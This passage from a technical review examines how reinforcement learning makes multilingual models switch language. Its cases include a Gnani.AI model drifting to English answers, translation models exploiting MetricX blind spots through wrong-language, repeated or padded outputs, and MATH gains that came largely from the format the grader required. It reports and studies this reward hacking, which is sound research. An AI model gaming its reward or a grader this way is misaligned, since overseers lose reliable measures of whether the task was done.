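Users who don't open the reasoning trace may not notice that a model reasoned in English, but an English answer to a Hindi question is an obvious failure. Most training experiments so far have measured the language of the reasoning or of the whole response, so they don't show whether the language of the final answer also changes.

### Stray words after preference tuning

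An early sign of the problem appeared in preference tuning, which trains a model to favor the preferred response in each pair. In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues tuned Cohere's Command R Base model on example responses and then applied preference tuning. They did this once with English data only and once with multilingual data. The table shows the models' line-level and word-level pass rates before and after preference tuning.

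| Tuning data | Prompts | Every line in the right language | No stray words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | In the target language | 77.8% → 74.3% | 96.2% → 90.9% |
| English | In English, requesting another language | 78.3% → 85.7% | 91.7% → 87.4% |
| Multilingual | In the target language | 98.3% → 98.9% | 95.5% → 93.4% |
| Multilingual | In English, requesting another language | 78.2% → 89.4% | 90.0% → 86.9% |

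Stray English words became more common in all four comparisons, even though the line-level rate improved in three of them. Part of the increase could be a side effect of the measure, because the word-level rate leaves out responses that fail the line test, and those that newly pass may contain more stray words. This can't easily explain the top row, where both rates fell.

Marchisio and colleagues hypothesize that preference tuning may lower the probability of the words it trains on, which makes rarer words relatively more likely. If so, training on English should make common English words less likely, but these words appeared more often in their test. The experiment also does not show that the preference data rewarded English.

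These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) shows that preference tuning can also reduce mixing if the training pairs favor single-language responses over mixed ones. In *TLPO* (2026), 96.7% of responses passed a language check before any targeted training, but English counted as neutral in this setting, so the check may have missed English words.

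The best commercial models of late 2025 made few such errors. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counted translations that contained at least one character from an unintended script. GPT-5-Chat put Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of its translations and Latin characters in 0.67%. The rates were 0.00% and 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 2.27% and 5.07% for Qwen3-235B.

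Some of these errors may have little to do with rewards. At points where Qwen3-8B might slip into another language, a token in the right language was among its three most likely choices 99.3% of the time. The model's output layer also tends to give tokens from well-resourced languages longer vectors, which raises their scores regardless of context. This could produce a stray Chinese character even if no reward had favored Chinese. None of these newer measurements compares one model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show that the training caused the errors.

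### A model that began answering in English

Gnani.AI, an Indian company, published such a comparison in November 2026. Raj and colleagues studied the company's 30-billion-parameter model, which uses about 3 billion parameters at a time. It covers English and eight Indian languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. The model first learned from example responses, 64% in English and 36% in Indian languages. After that stage, it used the requested script in at least 93.5% of its answers.

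The company then trained the model with a variant of GRPO on four kinds of task:

- mathematics problems, where a judge checked the final answer;
- structured outputs, which had to fit a template for machine-readable data;
- a workplace assistant that operates software tools;
- multiple-choice questions.

No reward included a term for language or script. The table compares the model before training and after 40 steps. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, and chrF++ measures a similar overlap for translations.

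| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 48.69 | 84.76 | +36.07 |
| XQuAD-English, F1 | 67.15 | 78.86 | +11.71 |
| XQuAD-Indic, F1 | 36.51 | 17.19 | −19.32 |
| IndicQA, F1 | 26.36 | 17.72 | −8.64 |
| XorQA-Indic, F1 | 16.16 | 44.09 | +27.93 |
| Translation to Indian languages, chrF++ | 14.55 | 36.33 | +21.78 |

XQuAD gives the model a passage and a question, and the answer is a short phrase from the passage. The English and Indic versions have the same 1,190 items, so a general loss of reading skill would have lowered both scores. Instead, the share of Indic questions the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The grader checks for the phrase in the language of the passage, so a correct English translation usually scores zero.

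In a companion paper, *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*, Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026) conclude that the decline "is mainly a change of output language". They checked whether the model was instead putting correct phrases inside longer sentences. Using a grader that tolerated the extra prose changed the average F1 by at most 0.24 points.

The model could probably still read the passages. According to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, accuracy roughly doubled among the answers in the target script. But the model's own behavior determined which questions it answered in that script, and they may have been the easier ones.

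The English and Indic tests also differ in ways other than language. The company trained on only eight of the twelve languages in XQuAD-Indic. The English version shows the model an example from the test set itself, while the Indic version takes its example from elsewhere. These differences affect comparisons between the tests, but they can't explain why the same model's answers to the same Indic questions switched to English.

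The drift did not affect every task. The model improved at translating into Indian languages and on XorQA-Indic, which has English passages but requires answers in an Indian language, so it had not lost its ability to write these languages. Raj and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that reinforcement learning improved English skills broadly but Indic skills mainly on tasks that resembled the training tasks.

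Training also changed how the model formatted its answers. On MATH, an answer counts as final only if it is in a box. The share of responses with a box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. About 95% of the gain on MATH came with the increase in boxing. Raj and colleagues have not regraded the unboxed answers to find out whether the model solved many more problems than before or mostly learned to present its solutions in the form the grader required.

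### Did English answers earn more?

Raj and colleagues looked for a push towards English in the rewards that the model received during training. They took prompts for which the model had sampled answers in both Latin and Indic scripts, and calculated for each prompt

d = average reward of Latin-script answers − average reward of Indic-script answers

The difference averaged 0.168 over 1,148 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.149 to 0.187, but it varied greatly between tasks.

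| Task | Share of these prompts | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Structured outputs | 43.4% | +0.259 |
| Workplace assistant | 19.3% | +0.248 |
| Multiple choice | 7.5% | +0.103 |
| Mathematics | 29.8% | +0.001 |

Comparing answers to the same prompt rules out prompt difficulty as the reason for a difference in reward, but it doesn't show that the script caused the difference. Suppose a Hindi prompt asks for a record with the fields "name" and "date". One answer keeps the English field names, as the template requires, and another translates them and fails. The first answer earns more because it is correct, but it also contains more Latin letters.

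A better test, which Raj and colleagues have not run, would change only the script or language of a single answer, leave any code and field names alone, and score both versions.

The figure also depends on which answers are included. The main estimate leaves out answers shorter than 20 characters, because a lone number or option letter is little evidence of which language the model used. Including them lowers the average difference to 0.066, and in mathematics Indic-script answers then earn 0.082 more than Latin-script ones. A second training run, with similarly incomplete records, gave a difference of 0.115. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so none of these numbers directly measures how strongly training favored either script.

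The difference in mathematics was near zero, even though earlier experiments found the strongest pull towards English reasoning there. This classification ignored the reasoning trace, so a model that reasoned in English and answered in Hindi counted as answering in Hindi. A model can therefore get the benefit of English reasoning without giving the user an English answer.

The records also show how the drift became self-sustaining. In fresh samples, the share of prompts that drew answers in both scripts fell from 1.7% at step 20 to 0.9% at step 30 and to zero at step 40, by which point a language reward would have had nothing to reinforce.

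### Rewarding the requested script

The company also trained a sibling model from the same starting point, adding an Indic instruction-following task and a new reward:

R = R_task + 0.3 R_lang − 0.3 R_rep

R_task is the share of the prompt's instructions that the answer follows. R_lang is the share of the answer's words that are in the target script, excluding the reasoning. An automatic check separates languages that share a script, such as Hindi and Marathi. R_rep penalizes repetition anywhere in the response. A malformed answer gets −0.25.

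If neither answer contains repetition, a Hindi answer that follows three of four instructions earns 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05, slightly more than an English answer that follows all four. A Hindi answer that follows only two earns 0.8, so the language term can't make up for large failures at the task.

| Test | Start | Released model | Sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD-Indic, exact match | 18.84 | 12.86 | 32.00 |
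| IndicQA, exact match | 12.77 | 12.22 | 23.46 |
| Indic instructions, native texts | 40.52 | 33.05 | 60.00 |
| Hindi instructions | 52.71 | 50.59 | 72.29 |
| MATH | 48.69 | 84.76 | 86.76 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.92 | 74.38 | 65.42 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.35 | 61.27 | 48.21 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 66.67 | 77.26 | 63.34 |

The sibling model did far better than the released model on all four Indic tests that had declined, and it kept the gain on MATH. But it scored 13.06 points lower than the released model on programming and 13.92 lower on MMLU-Pro, which put it below the starting model on both. The two trained models have almost identical averages across 33 measures, at 0.661 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the average hides these differences.

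The language term may not have caused these drawbacks. The sibling model also had a different mix of tasks, a repetition penalty, eight samples per prompt instead of sixteen, and a limit on how much GRPO could magnify small differences in reward. Any of these could have lowered the programming score, and the added Indic tasks alone might have produced the recovery.

The papers describe the sibling's use of the right script differently. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that the new reward "restores the language convention", while Raj and colleagues, who compare the sibling with the starting model, write that the reward does not restore script compliance. On translated instructions, 95.1% of the starting model's answers were in the right script, against 84.6% of the sibling's. On instructions based on native texts, the rate fell only from 99.9% to 98.7%.

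A comparison with the released model is more favorable to the new reward, but it is uncertain because two evaluations of that model on the native-text instructions gave rates of 5.4% and 54.2%, and the team has not explained the discrepancy. Both figures are far below the sibling's 98.7%, so the new training recipe probably did prevent much of the drift, at least on this test.

In an earlier attempt, the company used only Indic prompts and an Indic-only reward, and the model began answering English prompts in Indian scripts. On such data, a policy that always writes in an Indian script gets the same reward as one that follows the user's language, so training on that reward can't favor the second. The company therefore included 1,509 English prompts, 9.9% of the total, in the final mixture, with Latin as their target script.

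The share of answers in the right script also depended on how the prompt indicated the language. When prompts named Hindi, the share rose from 38.4% to 90.5% over 20 training steps. When prompts only implied the language or referred to it indirectly, the share stayed near zero. This might help explain why the released model wrote English answers about Hindi passages but still translated well, since a translation request has to specify a language.

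### A judge that reads the whole answer

The four original graders either could not detect a change of language or did not take it into account. In a second round, the company replaced them with an LLM judge that read each answer in full. The judge was trained on 262,834 comparisons, 72.4% of them from the company's own Indic preference data. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, it scored 90.8, while a model about nine times its size scored 87.3.

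Training the sibling against this judge for 20 steps cut its XQuAD-Indic F1 from 50.44 to 17.67, even though the reward included a bonus of 0.25 for matching the prompt's script and a penalty of 0.15 for a clear mismatch. F1 also fell, to 19.34, without these and some other additions, so the additions did not cause the decline.

The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model went back to English. Over the same 20 steps, its score for following Indic instructions based on native texts rose from 60.00 to 63.96. Raj and colleagues suggest that the judge preferred fuller answers to bare phrases, though they did not measure this preference. Longer answers get a lower F1 even when they are right. If the reference answer has two words and the model answers with a twenty-word sentence containing both, the precision is 0.1 and the recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 18 out of 100.

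When the company trained the released model against the same judge, answers grew longer, and many were still in the wrong script. After 50 steps with the basic reward, the median answer had 153 characters, and 43.7% of answers were at least half in Indic characters. With the script bonus and other additions, the median fell to 83 characters and the share rose to 53.1%. A judge that can detect an answer's language therefore offers limited protection if its scores depend more on something else.

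In a third round, the company repaired the damage by distillation. The damaged model wrote its own responses, and the training moved its probabilities at each token towards those of the sibling as it stood before the judge round. The training used no reward for the task or the language. After 20 steps, F1 had recovered to 47.13, about 90% of the way to its earlier level. The median answer had 26 characters, compared with 18 for the sibling, and 83.2% of answers were mainly in Indic script.

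Such a quick recovery suggests that the model had kept most of the underlying ability and had changed how it answered. It doesn't prove this, because the sibling's predictions also carry information about the correct answers. The method also needs a good earlier version to copy, and Raj and colleagues tested the repaired model only on XQuAD-Indic.

### Which cause fits?

The best explanation for the released model's drift is that the reward omitted a requirement. The company wanted answers in the user's language, but the reward did not require them, and the model stopped giving them on the passage tests. A capability gap is unlikely to explain those results, since answering in English lowered the score. The model also answered English prompts in Indian scripts when only Indic text was rewarded, which again suggests an omitted requirement because English was its stronger language.

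But something must also have pushed the model towards English. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a model that had learned to reason in Greek still did so 98.2% of the time after training with a reward for accuracy alone. The Gnani.AI model also used the right script very consistently at the start, but it already answered some Indic passage questions in English, which training could then amplify.

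The structured-output and workplace tasks are the most likely source of the push toward Latin script, because Latin-script answers earned about a quarter of a point more there. Those answers may have been better, for example because they used the right field names (a capability gap), or the graders may have undervalued equally good Indic answers (a scoring gap). The evidence isn't enough to tell which. Drift could also have spread from the English prompts that dominated training, much as the switch to Chinese spread to questions outside the training set in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues.

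This evidence comes mainly from one training run of one model, with no breakdown by language and no human evaluation. But it agrees with what Li and colleagues found for visible reasoning. Their model abandoned the requested language when it was rewarded for correctness, but kept to it 99.8% of the time when the reward included a language term.

Under the broad definition, the released model's switch to English counts as reward hacking if it helped the model earn reward during training. Under the strict definition, it counts only if the graders undervalued Indic answers, which nobody has tested.

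## Are a reward's blind spots in a weaker language exploited?

Machine translation offers the clearest test of whether training exploits a scorer's mistakes. A quality estimation model scores a translation against its source text, without needing a human translation for comparison. This makes such models attractive for weaker languages, which have few human translations. Their scores agree well with people's ratings of ordinary translations, but reinforcement learning also produces unusual outputs that score well for the wrong reasons.

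### A score that ignores the target language

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model that translates between about 100 languages. The reward came from MetricX, a leading quality estimation model whose scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). For training, they chose language pairs that the model translated badly but not hopelessly.

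Training on the MetricX score alone raised the share of the model's translations that were in the wrong language from 7.67% to 92.43%. The table shows how MetricX scored several kinds of bad output for one English sentence about gymnastics safety, which the model apparently had to translate into Chinese. It also gives scores from xCOMET, another translation scorer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Fault | Output | MetricX | xCOMET |
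|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | A Korean translation | −2.36 | 97.90 |
| No translation | The sentence reworded in English | −3.08 | 99.19 |
| Added content | A Chinese translation with an extra clause about athletes not having to worry about safety | −2.05 | 81.06 |
| Repetition | A Chinese translation, followed by a label and the same translation again | −2.91 | 89.97 |

The paper gives the second xCOMET score as −99.19, presumably a misprint. All four outputs score near the top of the MetricX scale. Liu and colleagues give no score for a correct translation of the sentence, so the table doesn't show how much a model would gain from each fault.

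The wrong-language output scored well because MetricX receives only the source sentence and the translation, not the language the user asked for. The reworded English sentence benefits from the same omission because it has almost the same meaning as the source.

Repetition works differently because MetricX can also score a translation against a human reference, in which case its input contains the source, the translation and the reference. A model that writes its translation twice produces an input of the same form, in which the second copy matches the first exactly. In the example, both copies replace gymnastics with sport in general, but the score is still high. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to repeat its translation in 100% of its outputs, but the larger models did not.

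Liu and colleagues also list omitted content as a fault, but the evidence for it is less direct. The average output shrank from 83 tokens to 40, below the human translations' average of 62. This suggests a change from padding to omission, but a switch to English would also shorten outputs that kept all their content, because most tokenizers split English into fewer tokens than other languages.

The paper's main text does not name the language that the model switched to, but the figure of 92.43% suggests that it was always English. The test had 14 groups of 101 translation directions, one group into and one out of each of seven languages: English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili. English is the target in 107 of these 1,414 directions, 101 in the group into English and one in each of the six groups out of the other languages. A model that always wrote English would therefore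 use the wrong language in the other 1,307, which is 92.43%.

Always writing any of the other six languages would give the same figure, but the xCOMET scores fit English best. Translations into the seven languages averaged 0.13 after training. If that row of the results uses a scale from 0 to 1, this average is consistent with one-seventh of the outputs scoring about 0.9 and the rest scoring zero, because the evaluation gave wrong-language outputs the minimum score. Of the seven languages, only English normally gets scores of about 0.9.

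If this inference is right, the run is a case of drift to the dominant language under a faulty reward. The model started out much better at translating into English (xCOMET 88.7) than into Swahili (53.7), so a scorer that ignores the target language would tend to give English outputs more reward, even if it judged quality accurately in every language. The drift would then result from the missing language requirement combined with the model's weaker translation into Swahili. Since a translation into the wrong language is normally a failed translation, this counts as reward hacking under both the strict and the broad definitions.

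As in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, the KL penalty was too weak to prevent the switch. With β at 0.01, the penalty for going from 5% English to 100% would be only about 0.03 (0.01 × ln 20) on a 25-point reward scale.

### Does the exploit need a weak language?

An earlier experiment found similar faults in well-resourced languages. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained translation models by repeatedly sampling eight translations of each sentence and fine-tuning on the one with the highest quality estimation score. In one Chinese-to-English example, the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. A German translation scored 4.58, and an English one that added five invented rules for responsible drinking scored 5.60.

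The next table shows average translation quality before and after this training, measured with BLEURT, a metric that compares translations with human ones. The well-resourced pairs were English-Chinese and English-German, and the others were Ukrainian-English and Ukrainian-Czech. The last column is for a version of the method that rejects any translation in the wrong language or of an implausible length.

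| Starting model | Language pairs | Before | Score alone | With rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Well-resourced | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Lower-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| NLLB-200-1.3B | Well-resourced | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| NLLB-200-1.3B | Lower-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

The one collapse happened in the lower-resource setting, but Llama improved by 11 points on the same languages with the same scorer, so weak languages alone don't explain it. The collapse also affected translation from Ukrainian into English, where BLEURT fell from 62.7 to 33.2, while translation from English into Ukrainian improved from 70.2 to 72.5. If the scorer had failed mainly because it couldn't judge Ukrainian text, the drop would more likely have been in translation into Ukrainian.

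He and colleagues found that the collapsed model often wrote in the wrong language. COMET, another metric that uses human translations, did not detect the problem, and the model's score rose from 71.2 to 73.6. COMET is closely related to the scorer that supplied the reward, so it may have the same weakness.

These examples suggest that the wrong-language exploit works mainly because the scorer ignores the target language. The repetition exploit depends on the scorer's input format. Added and omitted content are less clear cases, because a scorer has to compare the meaning of both texts to detect them and may do this less accurately in Swahili than in Chinese. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would add the same clause to translations in several languages and compare the changes in score.

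A model's weakness in a language can still make an exploit more likely. A model that translates badly into Swahili can gain more reward by writing English instead than one that translates well, and it may already write English more often before training.

Training can favor English even without an obvious exploit. With a different scorer and wrong-language outputs excluded, NLLB's BLEURT score rose from 52.5 to 71.8 for German to English and from 48.4 to 62.9 for Chinese to English. It fell by less than a point in the opposite directions. He and colleagues suggest that training concentrated on English because improving it was the quickest way to raise the reward. The translations into English also started out much worse, leaving more room to improve.

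### Repairing the translation reward

Liu and colleagues added a language check and a word alignment score to the MetricX reward:

r(x, y) = −25, if translation y is in the wrong language

r(x, y) = MetricX(x, y) + 20 · F1(x, y′), otherwise

Here x is the source sentence, and y′ is the translation with any passages in another language masked. Since −25 is the lowest possible MetricX score, a translation in the wrong language can never receive a higher reward than one in the right language.

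The alignment score uses a multilingual model to find pairs of words with similar meanings in the two sentences. If the source has m words, the translation has n and the model finds a pairs, then

precision P = a/n, recall R = a/m, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

For example, if a 20-word sentence has a 20-word translation and every word in both has a match, F1 is 1, which adds 20 points to the reward. Ten unmatched extra words lower the precision to 0.67 and F1 to 0.8, so the bonus falls to 16. Leaving out half of the translation instead lowers the recall to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, for a bonus of about 13.

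The word alignment score created a new incentive to code-switch, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. The language identification tool often missed this mixing, so Liu and colleagues added a second tool that finds and masks passages in another language before the alignment score is calculated.

They then tested how much each part of the reward contributed. The table uses spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text into pieces consistently across languages.

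| Reward | spBLEU, from the seven languages | spBLEU, into the seven languages | Wrong language | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.73 | 18.81 | 7.67% | 83 |
| MetricX alone | 1.47 | 3.27 | 92.43% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 13.71 | 3.96% | 79 |
| Full reward | 18.11 | 20.87 | 4.44% | 65 |

The language check stopped the switch, but the model still scored lower on spBLEU than before training, a drop that Liu and colleagues attribute to added content. The xCOMET scores, however, were slightly higher with the language check alone than with the full reward. Neural metrics can therefore share a weakness with the reward, so Liu and colleagues relied on spBLEU to choose the weight of 20 for word alignment. A weight of 25 gave worse results on all three of their metrics.

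The full reward also improved translation in other evaluations. The average score given by Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the translations with access to human translations, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's translations from English into Kannada in 51% of cases and rated the two models equal in 39%. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%. The evidence on language consistency is less independent, because the same language identification tool supplied part of the reward and measured the result. If the model had learned to exploit that tool's mistakes, the measured error rate would not show it.

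*ExTrans* (2025) scores translation quality only from English to Chinese, because LLM judges may be unreliable in low-resource languages. For other directions, the reward checks only the format and the output language, and the method relies on skills carrying over from English-to-Chinese translation.

### Reward models trained in another language

The strongest evidence that an imperfect reward can still work across languages comes from *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024). They trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve a policy in another. They did this for summarization in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and for dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian.

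They applied the rewards through reinforcement learning and through best-of-n selection. Best-of-n selection samples n responses (64 here) from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest score. They measured success by the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the result to the original policy's output. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

The table compares an English reward model with one trained in the language of the summaries. GPT-4 was the judge.

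| Summary language | Best-of-64, same-language reward | Best-of-64, English reward | RL, same-language reward | RL, English reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 49.0% | 52.6% | 59.8% | 59.4% |
| Spanish | 59.8% | 62.7% | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| Russian | 63.0% | 70.2% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Turkish | 66.6% | 67.0% | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| Vietnamese | 56.5% | 62.1% | 61.6% | 61.2% |

With best-of-64, the English reward model did better in all five languages, by an average of about 4 points. With reinforcement learning, the averages were almost identical. Not every transfer worked, since a Russian reward model made English summaries slightly worse under best-of-64, with a win rate of 46.5% according to another judge, PaLM-2-L.

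People also preferred the summaries from policies trained with foreign-language rewards. Under reinforcement learning, these policies won 58.7 to 66.2% of comparisons in English and Spanish, while policies trained with same-language rewards won 61.4% and 62.7%. Each figure comes from 250 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 6 points. These results are good evidence that foreign-language rewards helped, but they do not establish that those rewards helped more than same-language ones.

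For dialogue, the human evaluation covered only best-of-64, with 100 comparisons for each combination. A Spanish reward model improved responses more than an English one did, both in English (71.4% against 67.6%) and in Spanish (56.4% against 52.0%).

Wu and colleagues do not report checking the output language. The prompts named the language to use, and the policies had already learned from examples in that language. The human evaluators were native or advanced speakers, so they would have noticed if the Spanish summaries had switched to English. Humans did not evaluate the German, Russian, Turkish or Vietnamese summaries, and the instructions to the LLM judges stated that both summaries were in the right language.

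The evaluation could also have missed small language errors. Its instructions, used for both people and LLM judges, defined a coherent summary as one that is easy to understand and "free of English errors", even when the summaries were in another language. They also gave being understandable more weight than being free of grammar errors. The win rates are therefore weak evidence about whether a foreign-language reward lets grammatical errors accumulate.

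### Why might a foreign reward model work better?

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model overvalues certain words in its training language. A Spanish policy can exploit a Spanish reward model by using those words more often, but it can't easily exploit an English reward model this way because it rarely writes the English words that the model overvalues.

One test of this used a "bag-of-words" method, which predicts each reward model's scores from the words in a text and ignores their order. It explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model and the text were in the same language, and 63% when they were in different languages. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small. Words can also predict scores for good reasons, such as when a summary mentions the main people in a story. A stronger test would identify the overvalued words and check whether training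 made the policy use them more.

Wu and colleagues' other evidence is also weak. Policies trained with foreign-language reward models beat those trained with the target-language reward model less often when the latter was the judge. This could be because the same-language policies exploited that model's quirks, but any policy tends to do well on the score it was trained to maximize. They also translated the preference data into the target language and trained new reward models on it. These did slightly worse than the original foreign-language models, with an average win rate of 57.5% compared with 58.8%, but translation errors could explain the difference.

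If the explanation is right, it holds only while the policy stays in the target language. A Spanish policy that sometimes answered in English could produce the English words that the reward overvalues, and training could then reward it for switching.

### English preference data and translated responses

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, trained reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs and on translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They tested the models on translated versions of RewardBench. On average, the English reward models were 3 to 4% more accurate than those trained in the test language.

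That average includes reasoning items, which can make an English reward model look better at judging Chinese conversation than it is. With Llama-3.2-3B as the base model, the English reward model scored 79.3% on the Chinese reasoning items, 26.7 points above the Chinese reward model. On ordinary Chinese chat, it scored only 54.7%, close to chance and 14 points below the Chinese model.

The English reward model's overall advantage also nearly disappeared with a larger base model, Qwen2.5-7B. It was ahead by about a point in Italian, Korean and Chinese, and behind by about a point in Spanish. The other reward models were trained on machine-translated data, which may explain part of their disadvantage. Hong and colleagues propose instead that training on English does less damage to the base model's internal representations of other languages. They found that training on other languages, especially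 Korean, made the representations of the same text in different languages more alike.

They also used the reward models to choose the best and worst of four responses to each prompt, then trained a policy to prefer the better ones. According to GPT-4o, the English reward model did better than the target-language ones in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and matched the Chinese one in Chinese. A single round of training on so few responses per prompt gives the policy few opportunities to discover unusual exploits.

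Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, took the reward from a policy that had already learned English preferences. They compared the probability that this policy gives to a response with the probability under the model it started from:

reward = β · log[π_English-tuned(y | x) / π_reference(y | x)] − α · length

A response scores highly if learning English preferences made it more likely. They tried three ways of scoring a response in another language, such as German:

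- pair the German response with the English prompt and an instruction to answer only in German;
- pair the German response with the German prompt;
- translate the German response into English and pair it with the English prompt.

On 100 pairs of responses each in Spanish, Russian, German and French, scoring with the English prompt agreed with GPT-4o's preferences about 65% of the time on average. Scoring with the original prompt agreed 56% of the time, and scoring the translation agreed 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The pairs came from the first method, which may have favored it.

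Training on scores of translated responses made the policy worse in all four languages that needed translation, but not in English. Yang and colleagues suggest that translation distorted the responses. Translating into English can also hide faults from the scorer, since a fluent translation may remove grammatical errors or turn a mixed-language response into plain English. The experiment doesn't show which of these effects caused the decline.

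Their best method raised the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 13.7% to 26.4% over two rounds of training. The length-corrected win rate rose less, from 12.3% to 18.2%. In the first round, removing the length penalty made responses 22% longer and raised the uncorrected win rate, but lowered the corrected one. A preference for long answers can therefore transfer from English to other languages, and the policy can exploit it without changing language.

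### Weak judges and longer training

The languages in these experiments were mostly well resourced. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on such languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indic languages. Yang and colleagues, however, saw uneven improvement in weaker languages. Over two rounds, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

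*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for Tibetan. The policy first learned from 5,000 Tibetan–Chinese sentence pairs, then trained on about 90,000 more samples with a reward based on similarity of meaning. The similarity score rose from 0.56 to 0.72, and BLEU, which was not the reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026), a reward from a model trained to rate relevance led to wordy outputs that exploited the score.

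*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) is the closest test of a weakness in the judge's own grasp of a language. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues started with a policy pretrained on a large amount of Norwegian text. They used 1,000 English examples to teach it to follow instructions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on Norwegian prompts. The judge scored the overall quality of the responses but not their fluency.

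They repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency with a separate model, which agreed with the consensus of five native speakers in 85.5% of clear cases. The judges' own Norwegian scored between 39.0% and 84.2%, while the policies trained with these judges all scored between 92.1% and 94.2%. The judges' fluency had almost no correlation with the policies' fluency (0.067). Native speakers preferred one policy's Norwegian to its judge's in 91.8% of comparisons.

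This fluency rose from 87.5% to about 93% during the first 50 steps and did not fall with longer training. Samuel and colleagues attribute the low starting score to the earlier English examples, which had made the policy answer some Norwegian prompts in English. Reinforcement learning with an imperfect judge removed these English answers, moving the policy away from the dominant language.

This result shows that training doesn't always damage a quality the reward ignores. The policy wrote fluent Norwegian from the start, and awkward phrasing did not seem to earn more reward. A judge that systematically scored awkward phrasing higher, perhaps because it resembled English, could make the policy less fluent. The experiment covers only Norwegian, and its success depended on a policy that already wrote the language well, which isn't available for many low-resource languages.

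### Why the results differ

The failures in translation and the successes with foreign-language rewards are compatible, because the experiments gave the policies different opportunities to exploit the reward.

The exploits that training can find depend on the starting policy. In He and colleagues' experiment, the same scorer improved Llama but severely degraded NLLB on the same languages. Wu and colleagues also started from policies trained on translated examples. The win rate after reinforcement learning fell from 61.8% to 19.2% with a Vietnamese reward model and English summaries, and from 55.9% to 28.8% with an English reward model and German summaries. Some other combinations still worked well, and Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to training settings that they had not tuned for each case.

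Repeated training can also make a rare exploit common. Suppose that a fraction s of a policy's translations are in the wrong language, and that such a translation always gets the highest score when it appears among eight samples. If the policy then learns to reproduce the winners exactly, the wrong-language share after k rounds is

1 − (1 − s)^(8^k)

If s is 0.01%, the share is 0.6% after two rounds, 5% after three, 34% after four and 96% after five. Choosing the best of 64 samples once gives the same 0.6% as two rounds. Real training moves more slowly because a policy doesn't copy the winners perfectly, but He and colleagues observed the same pattern, with few wrong-language outputs early on and a surge later.

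Wu and colleagues' policies had less opportunity to reach such a surge. Best-of-64 never changes the policy, and their reinforcement learning runs for summarization updated it only during the last 1,000 of 3,000 steps, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1. In Russian, the KL divergence from the starting policy never exceeded 0.15, so the nearly equal win rates are weak evidence about what stronger training would do. In Vietnamese, it reached 4.37 with no obvious loss of quality, so weak training alone does not explain the lack of exploitation in every language.

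Whether a blind spot is exploited also depends on the task. In translation, the source and the output should be in different languages, so a scorer that isn't told the target language has no basis for penalizing a mismatch. In summarization and dialogue, the prompt and the response usually share a language, and some reward models give lower scores when they don't. This may have helped keep Wu and colleagues' policies in the target language, though a reward model trained only in English might instead score an English response to a Spanish prompt higher than a Spanish one. Their experiments can't show which is true, because their policies probably produced too few responses in the wrong language for training to reinforce.

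## Does training push text toward translationese?

A judge that prefers translationese might push a policy to write it. Language identification can detect a switch to English, but it wouldn't detect this change because the output would still be in the target language. Researchers have measured whether judges have this preference, but there is much less evidence that training against such judges changes how a policy writes. A policy may also pick up translationese from translated training data, whatever the reward.

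### Do judges prefer translationese?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested judges in 30 languages, ten each with high, medium and low resources. They took 200 items per language from Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset. They paired each human text with a back-translated version, which a translation model had produced by translating the text into another language and back. The two versions differed in length by at most 5%. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and only pairs with the same winner both times counted:

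bias severity = (pairs the machine version wins in both orders) / (pairs with the same winner in both orders)

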